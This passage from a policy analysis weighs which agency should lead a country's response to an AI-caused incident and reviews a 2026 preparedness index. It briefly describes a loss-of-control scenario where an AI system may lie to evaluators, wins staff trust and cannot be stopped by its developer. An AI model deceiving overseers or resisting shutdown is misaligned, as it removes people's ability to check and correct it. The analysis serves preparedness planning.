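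The centre ranks first again, by a wider margin than before. Somebody has to decide whether to switch off servers that hospitals depend on, and only elected ministers should accept that much harm on the public's behalf. They might also need emergency regulations and would certainly need help from other governments. If the cyber agency had been leading since hour 10, ministers would almost certainly take over at hour 30, and the country would lose two hours to a second handover at a critical point. A national law could now supply part of the missing power by letting a minister order the domestic cloud provider to disconnect the copies.

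The AI body also becomes more useful. In Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario, the company's evaluators don't believe they could tell whether the system was lying, and the system wins many employees' trust by producing useful scientific ideas. Even an honest developer could therefore give the government a false account of what its system was doing. The lead would want specialists from outside the company to check that account against records the system could not have altered.

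| Candidate | Original incident | Criminal misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of government | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cyber agency | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Sector regulator | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Intelligence chief | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| AI body | 5 | 5 | 4 |

These ranks reflect who could best make the most important decision in each version. Someone who gave more weight to public accountability would probably rank the intelligence chief lower in all three. The order of the top two depends less on the criterion, but it changes with the kind of incident, and at hour 10 of the original incident nobody knows which kind it is.

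### A default lead, a trigger and a separate planner

A mixed arrangement could remove the need to guess. Suppose the country makes its cyber agency the default lead for any unexplained failure that hits several institutions at once, whether or not anyone suspects AI. The sector authorities support it but keep their power to give orders to banks and ambulance services. The lead passes to the centre if one suspected source has disrupted two sectors, or if a developer reports that it cannot stop its system. The centre can decline the lead within an hour if the cyber agency is managing well. A separate body is responsible for planning.

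| Version of the incident | Hour 0 | Hour 10 | Hour 30 | Handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Cyber agency | Centre | Centre | 1 |
| Criminal misuse | Cyber agency | Cyber agency, because the centre declines | Cyber agency | 0 |
| Loss of control | Cyber agency | Centre | Centre | 1 |

In all three versions, the highest-ranked candidate leads from hour 10 onwards. The handover to the centre comes 20 hours before anyone knows that control has been lost, so it doesn't interrupt the response at its most dangerous point. This is also the only arrangement with a single lead at hour 0. The cyber agency would hear about the banks and the ambulances on the same morning and could ask both which suppliers they used. That might move the discovery at hour 10 several hours earlier, although the table doesn't include this possible gain.

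The main drawback is false alarms. Several banks can lose a service at once because of a bad update or a broken cable, and the cyber agency would start work on each case. Most would need only a few phone calls. The agency could hand the case back to the sector regulator as soon as somebody found an ordinary cause.

A more serious risk is that two bodies end up in charge. Britain runs that risk because the Cabinet Office leads alongside the lead departments. Under the mixed arrangement, the cyber agency has to move to a supporting role when the centre takes over, and everyone involved needs to hear about the change at the same time.

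The trigger also depends on someone suspecting a common source. If the two failures had happened a week apart, or if the banks and the ambulance services had used different suppliers that rented the same agent, engineers might not have connected them until the developer called. The trigger would also miss small intrusions like the Medicare breach, which need a separate notification rule.

The planner should probably be neither of the two leads. A cyber agency deals with attacks every day and would tend to postpone planning for something that has not happened yet. If the centre wrote the plan, nobody would be well placed to tell the prime minister's staff that their own part was poor. Either a department that knows emergency planning or an independent body could plan for AI incidents instead. CSET considers the Department of Homeland Security the natural body to lead American preparations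 for emergencies caused by misuse or loss of control, because it knows emergency planning and already works with the agencies responsible for each critical sector, though CSET says the department and those agencies would need more AI expertise. In Britain, the Covid-19 Inquiry recommended an independent statutory body for preparedness (Recommendation 10 in the UK government's response).

The planner's most valuable work would come before hour 0. It would have asked banks and ambulance services which suppliers they shared, and found that 40 banks and two cities depended on one company, which could only shut its agent out for all customers at once. The regulators could then have required separate controls for each customer. With those in place, ambulance dispatch would have been back within an hour of the incident's discovery, and nobody would have had to choose between ambulances and settlement.

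But a planner with no part in the response could easily write a plan that nobody uses. The cyber agency and the centre should both have to rehearse the plan, including the handover between them, and the developer and the supplier should take part. A plan would not give anyone power over the foreign developer either, but it could at least list the lead's contacts at the company and in its government, and the steps for keeping the agent out without their help.

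### How prepared countries are

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, an index published in November 2026, gives some idea of how many countries have the parts of such an arrangement. It assesses 24 countries, including Australia, Britain, the United States, China and three members of the European Union. Researchers answered 130 yes-or-no factual questions about each country, such as whether an emergency plan covers AI. They grouped the answers into 22 indicators and gave each country a tier for each indicator, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. The index describes countries in the top two tiers as having "relatively stable arrangements".

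| Indicator | What a country needs for at least tier A | Countries in tiers S and A |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination and regulation | Both a coordinating body and a regulator for AI, with published work from at least one; or only one of the two, with published coordination work and joint action by several departments | More than half |
| Risk monitoring | A body that monitors AI risks, a risk report, and either regular reports or warnings | 16 of 24 |
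| Emergency response | A plan that covers AI; coordination rules, a review or a record of recovery; and an exercise or a real response since 2024 | Around 40% |
| Cross-border exercises and warnings | A multinational exercise with an AI scenario, and either a sharing agreement or a joint warning | 7 of 24 |
| Incident reporting | An official channel, a legal duty to report, and a public record of handling an incident | 6 of 24 |

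Countries are better at watching for AI risks than at responding to them. In the invented incident, most of the 24 countries would probably have an office that had published a report on AI risks, but fewer than half would have a plan and some practice. High-income countries do better overall. Upper-middle-income countries have made progress on institutions and monitoring, according to the paper, but lag in dividing responsibility and working with other countries. The three poorer countries in the sample are especially weak in safety testing and in dividing responsibility. The paper gives no overall scores or ranking and warns against using its results to rank countries.

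For the top tier in emergency response, a country also needs a published review of an incident. For either of the top two tiers, a response to a real incident can count in place of exercises. That makes sense if the response went well, but a muddled one would count too. The researchers looked for exercises partly in the reports of regional groups such as APCERT, a network of cyber emergency teams in Asia and the Pacific. Those reports would not include an exercise that a government kept quiet.

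The index's main weakness is that it scores countries from public documents. "No" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they list, so a country with a good secret plan can look unprepared. The full text of Britain's cyber plan, for example, is behind a login. Conversely, China might get a yes on whether a plan covers AI because its national emergency plan mentions AI once, in a monitoring list. The index does not count general cybersecurity rules, so Australia might get little credit for its rule that the emergency management agency leads on any novel hazard, even though that rule would be more useful during an incident.

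The sponsor also has an interest in the results. The World Internet Conference is close to China's cyberspace regulator, and Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent contributed to the project, although a Cambridge academic helped lead it. The detailed criteria are public, so other researchers could repeat the work, but they would need newer evidence. The index stops at 31 August 2026, before Australia learned of the Medicare breach and before the United States created the Super Intelligence Force.

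None of the indicators covers who would lead the response to an AI-caused incident. The closest indicator is whether a country has a body that coordinates AI governance, but that body may only write strategies. A country could therefore reach the top tier for coordination and still have nobody in charge at hour 10.
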